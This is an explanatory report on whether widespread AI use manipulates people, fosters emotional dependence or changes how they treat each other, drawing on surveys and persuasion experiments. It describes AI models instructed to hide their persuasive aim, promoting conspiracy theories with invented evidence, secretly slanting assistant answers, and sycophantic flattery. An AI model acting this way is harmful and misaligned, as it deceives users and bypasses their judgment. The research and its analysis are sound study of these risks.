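# How widespread AI use affects manipulation, emotional dependence and the way people treat each other

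## What are the claims, and how many people do they concern?

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that people use for tasks, advice and conversation. AI companions are chatbots that people use mainly as a friend, partner or confidant, often because a company designed them for that purpose. Replika and Character.AI are two of the best known. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, put ChatGPT alone at 700 million weekly users, up from 200 million a year earlier, and companion services at tens of millions. People use these systems mostly for homework, searches and office work, but they also discuss quarrels, illnesses, voting and loneliness. Those conversations have led researchers, regulators and parents to ask how talking to AI affects people.

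This report covers three claims about widespread AI use: that AI manipulates people, that it makes them emotionally dependent, and that it changes how they treat each other. These claims are separate, though public debate tends to treat them as one. A chatbot can talk someone into a bad investment even if they feel no attachment to the chatbot, and someone can be deeply attached to an AI companion that never tries to change their mind. Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support the other two.

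### What the words mean

Persuasion means changing what someone thinks or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. An assistant persuades a user if it compares the costs of two mortgages and the user switches from one to the other as a result. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that bypasses people's judgment by deceiving them, hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness. The assistant would be manipulating the user if it recommended the second mortgage because the lender had paid for the recommendation, left out the payment, and invented a deadline to hurry the user. This would be manipulation even if the second mortgage were the better one.

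*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines manipulation in much the same way. It treats deception, which is deliberately causing a false belief, as a kind of manipulation. It excludes coercion, which forcibly removes options, and nudging, which rearranges how options appear. It also separates harm in the process from harm in the outcome, since an attempt to get around someone's reasoning wrongs that person whether or not it works.

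The distinction between manipulation and legitimate influence is easier to define than to apply to a transcript. A sympathetic remark before a piece of advice could be courtesy or leverage, and Bengio and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Experiments mostly record how far people's views moved, which doesn't show whether a good argument or a trick moved them, so many of the figures cited as evidence of AI manipulation strictly measure persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

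Emotional dependence is a felt need for continued contact with an AI, shown by distress at separation, reliance, or use the person cannot easily reduce. Frequent use alone does not count as dependence. A woman who chats with an AI companion every evening is not dependent if she doesn't mind when the service goes down, but she is if she lies awake until it comes back and has tried and failed to cut down.

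Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or approve of the user more than the facts or the situation warrant. For example, if a man says he shouted at his sister for arriving ten minutes late and asks whether he overreacted, a sycophantic assistant tells him that his feelings are valid and that she ought to respect his time. Sycophancy is relevant to all three claims because this approval could make him less wary of manipulation, more likely to return to the assistant for approval, and less likely to apologize to his sister.

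### Whom an effect can reach

Researchers use the term "spillover" for effects of one person's AI use on people who were not part of the conversation, like the sister, who never opened the app. Spillover is the second of three levels, between the effect on the user and the effect on a whole society once most people use AI. As an example of the third level, if most people took their grievances to a chatbot first, friends might stop expecting to hear them, and even someone who had never used a chatbot would get fewer calls.

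AI's effect on society can be worse or milder than its effects on individuals suggest. Akbulut and colleagues chose to study mild harms partly because a low level of harm to each person may add up to a large one across a population. Bengio and colleagues point out that exposure to competing viewpoints could limit the impact of any single source, so two rival campaigns with equally persuasive chatbots might largely cancel out. Researchers use formal models of how influence spreads to try to work out when each of these happens.

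### How to read the evidence

In an invented example of a randomised trial, a researcher recruits 2,000 adults and tosses a coin for each. Half take their everyday quarrels to an AI assistant for a month, and the other half, the control group, do not. Everyone then rates their willingness to apologise first after a quarrel from 0 to 100. The control group averages 60 and the AI group 56. Because only the coin decided who used the AI, the two groups should have started out alike in age, temper, marriage and everything else, apart from chance differences. The AI is therefore the likely cause of the gap. Chance could easily produce a 4-point gap between groups of 100, but would rarely do so between groups of 1,000.

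Researchers would report the gap as 4 percentage points, meaning the difference between two percentages or two positions on a 0–100 scale. (A rise from 10% to 14% is also 4 percentage points, though headline writers may call it a 40% increase.) To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. If the SD here is 20, the effect is 4/20, or 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, that moves the average AI user from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 42nd, a change too small to notice in a friend.

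What a trial measures also depends on what the control group does. In the experiments of Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read information cards that leaned towards one side, while the other participants talked to a model that argued for one side. The difference between the groups therefore shows what a conversation adds to slanted reading, rather than how it compares with reading nothing.

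Now suppose that each of the 2,000 has a partner. The partners of the AI users receive fewer apologies and become less willing to apologise. The trial doesn't measure this change, because nobody questioned the partners. If people in the two groups know each other, the trial also underestimates the effect on the AI users. Suppose the control group's average falls from 60 to 58 because the AI users around them apologise less. The researcher then compares 56 with 58 and reports an effect of 2 points instead of the real 4, which makes the AI look safer than it is.

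The effect on society is even harder to measure. If most of the country already used chatbots to settle quarrels and apologising first had become unusual, willingness might have dropped by 10 points among users and non-users alike. Both groups in the trial would then start 10 points lower, and the gap between them would still be 4 points. Randomising individuals cannot reveal the drop, because nobody lives outside the changed society to serve as a control. Researchers can instead randomise whole schools or towns, question the people around each user, or compare places where AI arrived at different times. These designs cost more, provide weaker evidence, or both.

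Much of the evidence about everyday use is correlational, which means it shows only that two things occur together. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). It found that 54% of those who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. AI may make children lonelier, lonely children may seek it out, or something else, such as a change of school, may cause both. Common Sense Media warns that a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

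Following the same people over time gives some evidence about cause. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to see whether chatbot use came before changes in loneliness or after them. This evidence is weaker than that from a randomized experiment, because a third factor can still drive both, affecting one sooner than the other.

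### How many adults use AI this way

The number of people concerned depends on the claim. Persuasion and sycophancy can affect anyone who asks an AI for information or advice. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reports that this was 49% of US adults according to the polling organisation Pew, up from 33% two years earlier. Emotional dependence presumably requires some emotional use of AI, and estimates of that use are lower and much less certain.

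In February 2026, 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% used them for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The country has roughly 270 million adults, so 4% is more than ten million people. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those 65 and over.

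British figures look far higher when they count any use over a year. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults before a month-long trial. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users (68%) used general-purpose assistants, and only 5% used products built for companionship. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) offers the explanation that emotional support often grows out of an ordinary task, as when a request for help with a resignation letter turns into a conversation about the boss.

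The 33% and Pew's 10% are closer than they look. The question behind the 33% covered three kinds of use on any occasion in a year, while Pew's named a single use in the present tense, which people may hear as a question about their habits. The choice of sample also affects the results. In the seven-country study *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), 59% of the British participants had used AI for emotional support. Growth since 2025 could explain some of that higher figure, but hardly all of it, and the census-matched figure is the safer guide to the British public.

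A survey from Elon University shows the effect of wording most clearly. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) counts 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". The label covers anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, the first of which was amusement. Two thirds of the group had used AI to entertain themselves, 38% for advice on personal matters, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. That means about 10% of all American adult internet users had used it for personal advice, 5% when lonely and 2% for romantic chat, which is close to what Pew found.

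The same respondents also answered similar questions differently. Only 32% ticked "discussing my feelings or things on my mind" as something they had done in the past six months, but 50% agreed that they use AI to "talk through personal problems or feelings". Agreeing with a ready-made statement is easy, so figures based on such statements are probably too high.

Company records give a different figure because they count conversations rather than people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are for things like emotional support, advice and companionship. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* compares a similar figure, 3%, with a US survey in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. These figures can both be true. For example, if a quarter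 of users seek emotional support in one out of eight conversations, that comes to about 3% of all conversations.

### Teenagers and young adults

Published shares for young people range from 12% to nearly three quarters. The low figures come from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 1,458 American teenagers, and from a nationally representative survey by the research company Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity. The highest is in the headline of Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes the newest survey, a Gallup poll of more than 16,000 people in 16 countries. The table also includes a British survey, Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), and a second Jed Foundation study, of 5,500 American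 students, reported in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US, ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | Getting emotional support or advice from chatbots | 12% |
| The Jed Foundation | US, ages 13–24 | Using generative AI for their mental health | 12% |
| Gault | 16 countries, ages 15–22, 2026 | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
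| Common Sense Media | US AI users, ages 9–17, March 2026 | Ever discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% |
| Autonomy | UK, ages 18–24, 2025 | Emotional advice or therapeutic support from an AI companion | 40% |
| OPB | US students, ages 9–17, 2025–26 | Schoolwork, and also company or help when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two thirds |
| Common Sense Media | US teenagers, 2025 | Ever using an AI companion | Nearly three quarters |

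The headline figure of three quarters covers more than social or emotional use. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* gives figures of 33% for social interaction and relationships and 12% for emotional or mental health support. Three separate American surveys have now found 12% when the question names emotional support or mental health. The 37% in the 2026 census of children comes from a more mildly worded question, and it includes many who had discussed feelings or problems with AI only rarely. Just 13% of the children who use AI did so at least weekly.

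The two-thirds figure needs the most caution because the Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with the charity, so they are not a random sample of the country. The figures also date from different times between 2025 and late 2026, so some of the spread may be real growth. Together, they suggest that about one American teenager in eight would say that AI gives them emotional support, and that perhaps a third have at some point talked to it about something personal.

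Few of these surveys measure dependence directly. In the Elon group, the Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 24% would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot", 36% would not miss it at all, and 35% find that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much. Common Sense Media found that 20% of children who use AI, and 42% of those who use it daily, would find a month without it somewhat or very hard. But that question was about AI in general, and 16% of the children who use it for homework have trouble doing the homework without it, so part of the difficulty may not be emotional. Surveys of users cannot count how many people AI has manipulated, because people who have been successfully misled do not know that it happened.

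## How far can a single conversation with an AI change opinions and actions?

Most evidence on AI persuasion comes from one kind of online experiment, which takes each participant about 15 minutes. Researchers measure a person's opinion, have the person talk with an AI, and measure the opinion again. More recently, they have also checked whether participants take any action afterward.

### The standard experiment

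Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how conversations with AI changed the opinions of 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants first rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a treatment group or a control group. The treatment group exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to argue for one side. The control group had no persuasive conversation. In many later experiments, the control group chats with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. Everyone then rated the statement again, and the effect was the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

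People may shift a little just from answering a question twice or from spending ten minutes with a chatbot. The control group has a neutral chat so that these shifts affect both groups equally. The first rating lets researchers check whether opponents moved or only people who already half agreed. An average effect of 9 points may mean that everyone moved 9 points, or that one person in ten went from 5 to 95 and the rest did not move.

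### How far opinions move

The experiment that drew wide attention to the method was Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which believers described a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. The journal *Science* later issued a warning about the paper. *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* (Phelan) explains that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Their corrected analysis, with 2,044 people, still shows a fall of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result twice (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy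 theories*).

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether talking to an AI model could change voters' preferences around the elections of 2024 and 2025. According to Scientific American, American participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, then talked to a model that argued for one of them. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved just over 2 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the average shift was about 10 points. According to the Spokesman-Review, roughly 1 in 10 Canadian and Polish voters switched to a different candidate, compared with 1 in 25 Americans.

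The average effect among the British participants in the 2025 experiments was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, moved people 41% further than a 200-word message the same model wrote.

Models are now also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash bonuses. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

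Much of the change fades. A month after the British conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effects of the conspiracy dialogues seem to have lasted better, though nobody followed those participants beyond two months.

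### Why dense facts persuade, and what they cost

The British experiments of 2025 compared eight ways of arguing. Some models were told to use stories, some to appeal to the participant's moral values, and some only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations and found that each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

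That count shows only that claims and persuasion rise together. The contest with the debaters came closer to testing whether making more claims causes more persuasion. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Because the models also became slower and briefer, this result can't be attributed to the number of claims alone. It also doesn't explain why more claims might persuade better. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a person finds convincing, or a long list may look like a strong case.

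Telling a model to persuade with facts can make its claims less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the claims from the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. They look more like a by-product of adding more and more facts. Accuracy doesn't have to fall, though. A fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims in the 2024 conspiracy dialogues as true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

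Participants are poor at noticing the difference. In the contest with the debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with the participant's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

The same method can spread false beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue for it or against it. In the first of their four experiments, with the model's safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Participants also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger. The standard version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, raised belief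 by almost as much, 11.9 points.

Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut that rise to 4.6 points and barely weakened its arguments against conspiracies. In about 15% of the conversations, the model no longer argued for the conspiracy theory. In the rest, it could still mislead people by selecting which true facts to present.

Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Conversations against a theory cut the share of people who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Conversations promoting a theory raised that share by no more than about 9 percentage points with any of the four models in that experiment, even though three of the four models substantially raised belief in the theory.

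### Real petitions and real money

Moving a slider to report an opinion takes almost no effort, and campaigners usually want people to act as well. So Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did. They ran two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both, using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, the treatment of mother pigs and the protection of trees.

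Each participant rated their support for a petition and for the organization behind it, then talked to a model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the model had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The control group talked to a model about a neutral subject. Everyone could then sign by entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organization and clicking a button. The researchers counted a signature only if the person completed every step.

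In the first experiment, with 8,000 participants in September 2025, a persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave the organization 8p more of the bonus they had earned and were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could switch to another charity. They did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money, but that result depended on one petition about child poverty.

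In the second experiment, with 9,950 participants in March 2026, persuasion raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 21% signed without persuasion and 40% with it. Participants were also 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct 25p to the organization. Better models may explain part of the increase in signing between the two experiments, but the researchers had also changed the instructions and some of the petitions.

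The second experiment compared eight strategies. For a petition about trees, a model might arouse sympathy or outrage, help the person plan when and how to sign, or tell them that they are someone who acts on their values. It might also lead them from small agreements to a pledge, or ask how they would feel if they did nothing. Two strategies used facts, one about the threat to woodland and one about what one signature can achieve. The eighth let the model combine all of these and raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2 and the step-by-step pledge at 20.6. Facts about the issue raised it the least, by 16.2.

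### Why information moved opinions but not signatures

That last place is surprising, because facts about the issue were among the best strategies for changing opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared each version of the conversation by its effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing. The versions that changed opinions most did not tend to produce the most signatures, which suggests that people weren't signing mainly because their opinions had changed. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

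These correlations are weak evidence by themselves. With only eight strategies, the true correlation behind a measured 0.18 could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and 15 combinations narrow the range only to about −0.5 to 0.5. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship harder to detect. And the correlations compare versions of the conversation rather than individuals, so they don't show that the people who signed were different from those who changed their minds.

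A direct comparison of the instructions is more convincing because it draws on thousands of people. In the first experiment, the instruction to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But the effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 percentage points for facts and 13 for the others. In the second experiment, facts raised signing by 16 points, compared with 20 for the other strategies. Versions that participants said taught them more also changed opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, but they did not produce more signatures.

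The most likely explanation is that the two effects happened to different people. Opinions moved mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. For example, a man who doubts that ancient woodland needs more protection might move from 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale after hearing ten new facts, but still be unlikely to sign. His neighbour already gives the maximum rating of 7, so the facts cannot raise it. But she has never got round to signing anything, and a conversation that ends with a plan to do it now may be enough to make her sign.

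The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions stayed the same only because they were already at the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern. The comparison between supporters and others was exploratory, so it needs a separate test. If that test confirms the difference, experiments that measure only opinions won't capture much of what AI could do for a campaign, since campaigns often win by getting existing supporters to act.

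### How far the results stretch

All these participants were paid for their attention. Outside a survey, people can close the window after one message, and few spend ten minutes hearing a chatbot argue for electoral reform. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) compared the two situations. One openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD, while eight weeks with a chatbot that argued its case only when the topic came up moved them by 0.034 SD.

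Participants may also try to give the answers researchers seem to want. This is unlikely to explain all of the change, because the effect on opinions lasted for months and people handed over their own email addresses.

The petition experiments also leave unclear how much of the effect came from the AI's skill. The control group spent seven minutes on a subject like recycling, while the treatment group spent that time thinking about the petition. A leaflet or a conversation with a neighbour might have raised signing as well. Every strategy added at least 16 points, which suggests that much of the effect came from attention to the cause.

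Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average donation by 21p and the fundraisers raised it by 7p. The persuader's skill evidently affected donations, although the fundraisers had to type, which is not how they usually work. About four and a half months later, the participants received another £1, and neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

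The actions also required little of participants. Signing a petition takes a minute, and participants donated from money they had only just received. Nobody has shown that a single conversation can change how someone votes in an election, whether they vaccinate a child or whether they donate every month.

An AI changes people's opinions less when they think it is politically biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found this when ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three rounds of messages.

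### When does this count as manipulation?

Participants in the experiments with voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the experiments lacked a hidden aim, which is one mark of manipulation. Their views still shifted, so persuasion does not depend on hiding the aim. Some of the models' claims were inaccurate despite instructions to be truthful. Such errors can mislead voters, but they are not the same as deliberate deception.

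The petition experiments are closer to manipulation, since the models had instructions to conceal their purpose. It was probably a mild case, because someone who hears seven minutes of reasons to protect trees and then a request to sign can guess the purpose, and the researchers explained it to everyone afterwards. In the conspiracy experiments, it was clearly manipulation when the model invented evidence. Those experiments also show that checking each claim is not enough to detect deception, because a model can deceive people by arranging true facts to support a false conclusion.

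Dense factual argument is the hardest case to judge. A long list of points may persuade people because it contains an argument they find good, which is ordinary persuasion, or because 300 words arrive at once and leave them no time to think of objections, which exploits a weakness even when every claim is true. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that fast, long messages may leave less room for critical thought. They expected opinions formed that way to fade faster than opinions changed by the human persuaders, but found no sign that they did.

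## Does AI persuasion work in everyday use?

In the experiments on persuasion, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. A campaigner who wants to persuade people with a chatbot must first find people willing to talk to it about the cause. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Paying participants for their attention guarantees that they receive the message, so these experiments measure only whether they accept it.

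### Getting people into the conversation

In two experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues found that a chat with one of Anthropic's Claude models was about as persuasive as a campaign advert or a video of a teacher making the same case. They estimated that, including the cost of reaching voters, a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But chatbots would be harder to scale up, because a campaign can buy more adverts more easily than it can find more people who want to chat.

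One advertising test suggests that it is hard to get people to talk about politics with an AI. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*, Yale researchers offered Facebook users a dollar to do so. They showed the advert to 8,000 people, and 73 stayed for at least two rounds of messages.

Some campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 used AI texting to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). In one campaign, 1.7% of voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept texting for an hour or more, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Out of 10,000 voters, that means 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. The low reply rate means a persuasive chatbot may get to talk to few people, but it doesn't show that the AI wrote badly, because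 people ignore most campaign texts whoever writes them.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. But the companies that run popular assistants already have that attention. They could tell an assistant to slip an opinion into its answers while it helps someone with a budget or a job application.

### An assistant with a hidden opinion

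Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Kalla tested this possibility in the summer of 2026. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The researchers built their own assistant, which had web search, voice and image generation like commercial assistants. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences.

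For the first four weeks, participants got used to the assistant by doing paid tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

- The stealth group (1,422 people) used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions.
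- The control group (1,106 people) used the assistant without those instructions.
- The overt group (632 people) also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. They chose basic income as the topic because few Americans have firm opinions about it and many everyday subjects lead to it.

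The secret instructions let the assistant add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation, and only when a topic like jobs, taxes or automation gave it a natural opening. For example, if a supporter of basic income asked how to manage on fewer shifts at work, the assistant would help with the budget, mention that some people propose a basic income, and add that such a scheme might cost more than it is worth.

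### Eight weeks against one conversation

The single overt conversation was about ten times as effective as eight weeks of stealth persuasion at moving opinions towards the side the assistant argued for. The table gives the results with 95% intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 SD (about 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
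| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical amount of text about basic income in a persuasive conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

The effect of stealth persuasion is small, and the data barely distinguish it from zero. On the hypothetical vote, they don't, and stealth persuasion might have gained anywhere from nothing to almost 4 points.

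The models could persuade people in a separate trial with 1,000 participants. A single conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

### Why the effect was so small

Many people in the stealth group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Kalla and his co-authors had expected almost everyone to have one, but after five weeks only a third had. They then changed the platform for all three groups, putting a story about the economy in each user's daily news digest and suggesting economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had had at least one such conversation. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

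AI would have had even fewer chances to persuade people on other political subjects. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%, or one in 2,500. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would raise abortion about once every five years.

But low exposure explains only part of the weak result. The 0.034 SD is an average over the whole stealth group, including the 40% who never encountered the subject. If those people did not change, the other 60% moved by an average of 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.057 SD. The researchers estimate 0.068 SD because they counted only people to whom the assistant had clearly argued its assigned side, about half the group. By either estimate, the people the assistant reached moved less than a fifth as far as those who had the overt conversation.

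The overt effect was ten to eleven times as large as the stealth effect. By the same calculation, limited exposure accounts for a factor of about 1.7 (1 / 0.60), and the weakness of the mentions accounts for the remaining factor of about 6.

The mentions were weak partly because they were short. They also appeared in answers about other subjects, whereas in the overt conversation the AI kept to one subject and could respond to the person's objections. Arguments against basic income often began by acknowledging its benefits, which probably softened them further.

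Timing may also explain some of the difference. The overt group gave their opinions right after the conversation, while people in the stealth group might have last read about basic income several weeks before giving theirs. In the British experiments of 2025, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the overt effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 SD, still more than twice the stealth effect on the people it reached. The researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how long the overt effect lasted.

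The stealth effect looked larger, at 0.099 SD, among participants whose conversations had included an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey. That would fit an effect that fades within days, but the comparison is not randomised, because these participants differed from the others in what they talked about and when.

### When the conversation is already about the subject

A hidden slant worked better in a side experiment that the same researchers ran in July, before the main one. For about a week, half the participants used an assistant secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health whenever social media came up, and to steer its web searches towards favourable evidence. The other half used an assistant that gave both sides. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which ensured that the subject came up.

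The slanted assistant moved opinions by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.101 SD three weeks later and 0.027 SD about nine weeks after the instructions ended, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An assistant can therefore shift opinions for some weeks without announcing its aim, if the user raises the subject. Because participants were paid, the experiment measures the effect of such conversations but not how often they would otherwise occur.

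People rarely talk to AI about elections. Kalla and his co-authors cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, six weeks before the midterms. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Politics, policy and social issues together made up about 5.75%. At a rate of 0.51%, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about one on elections every 20 weeks, although in practice some people will have many and most will have none.

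A small percentage of a very large number of conversations is still a lot of conversations. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. A voter who asks a chatbot which candidate to choose has already raised the subject and is attentive to the answer. The stealth experiment doesn't cover that situation, and the side experiment on social media is probably a better guide to it.

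### How far the result reaches

Kalla and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. That seems right when an assistant quietly slants its answers on a single issue, but the experiment is weaker evidence about other ways of using an assistant to persuade.

The study tested only one issue, basic income, which should have made persuasion easier for the assistant. Opinions on basic income are easier to change than opinions on abortion, and there are more opportunities to bring it up. A company could instead favour one party across hundreds of subjects, which would give it far more chances to influence users. The researchers reply that this would also give outsiders more chances to detect the bias, by repeatedly asking the assistant the same questions and checking whether its answers change.

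Chatbots that remember past conversations are harder to check for partisan slant. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a study in which Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask their own accounts the same election questions in the last days before the midterms. Each person asked twice with memory on and twice with it off, and two AI models rated every answer for partisan slant. The answers depended on who was asking, so an auditor who uses only a new, blank account could miss a slant that real users see.

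The experiment also tested only one set of instructions. A bolder assistant, or one trained to persuade, might be more persuasive. The researchers expect users to notice such an assistant and leave, but their evidence for this is fairly weak. The stealth group rated the assistant as more inclined to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and said they were less likely to keep using it (by 0.14 points). But they trusted it as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages. They may have stayed because they were paid, so only a test with unpaid users could show whether people leave.

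The experiment lasted eight weeks, but people may use an assistant for years. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for arguments met more than twice as many as those with few openings, but the measured effect on them was no larger. That estimate is imprecise, however, and is also consistent with an effect that grew in proportion to the number of arguments. The experiment can't show whether a year of such arguments would have more effect than two months.

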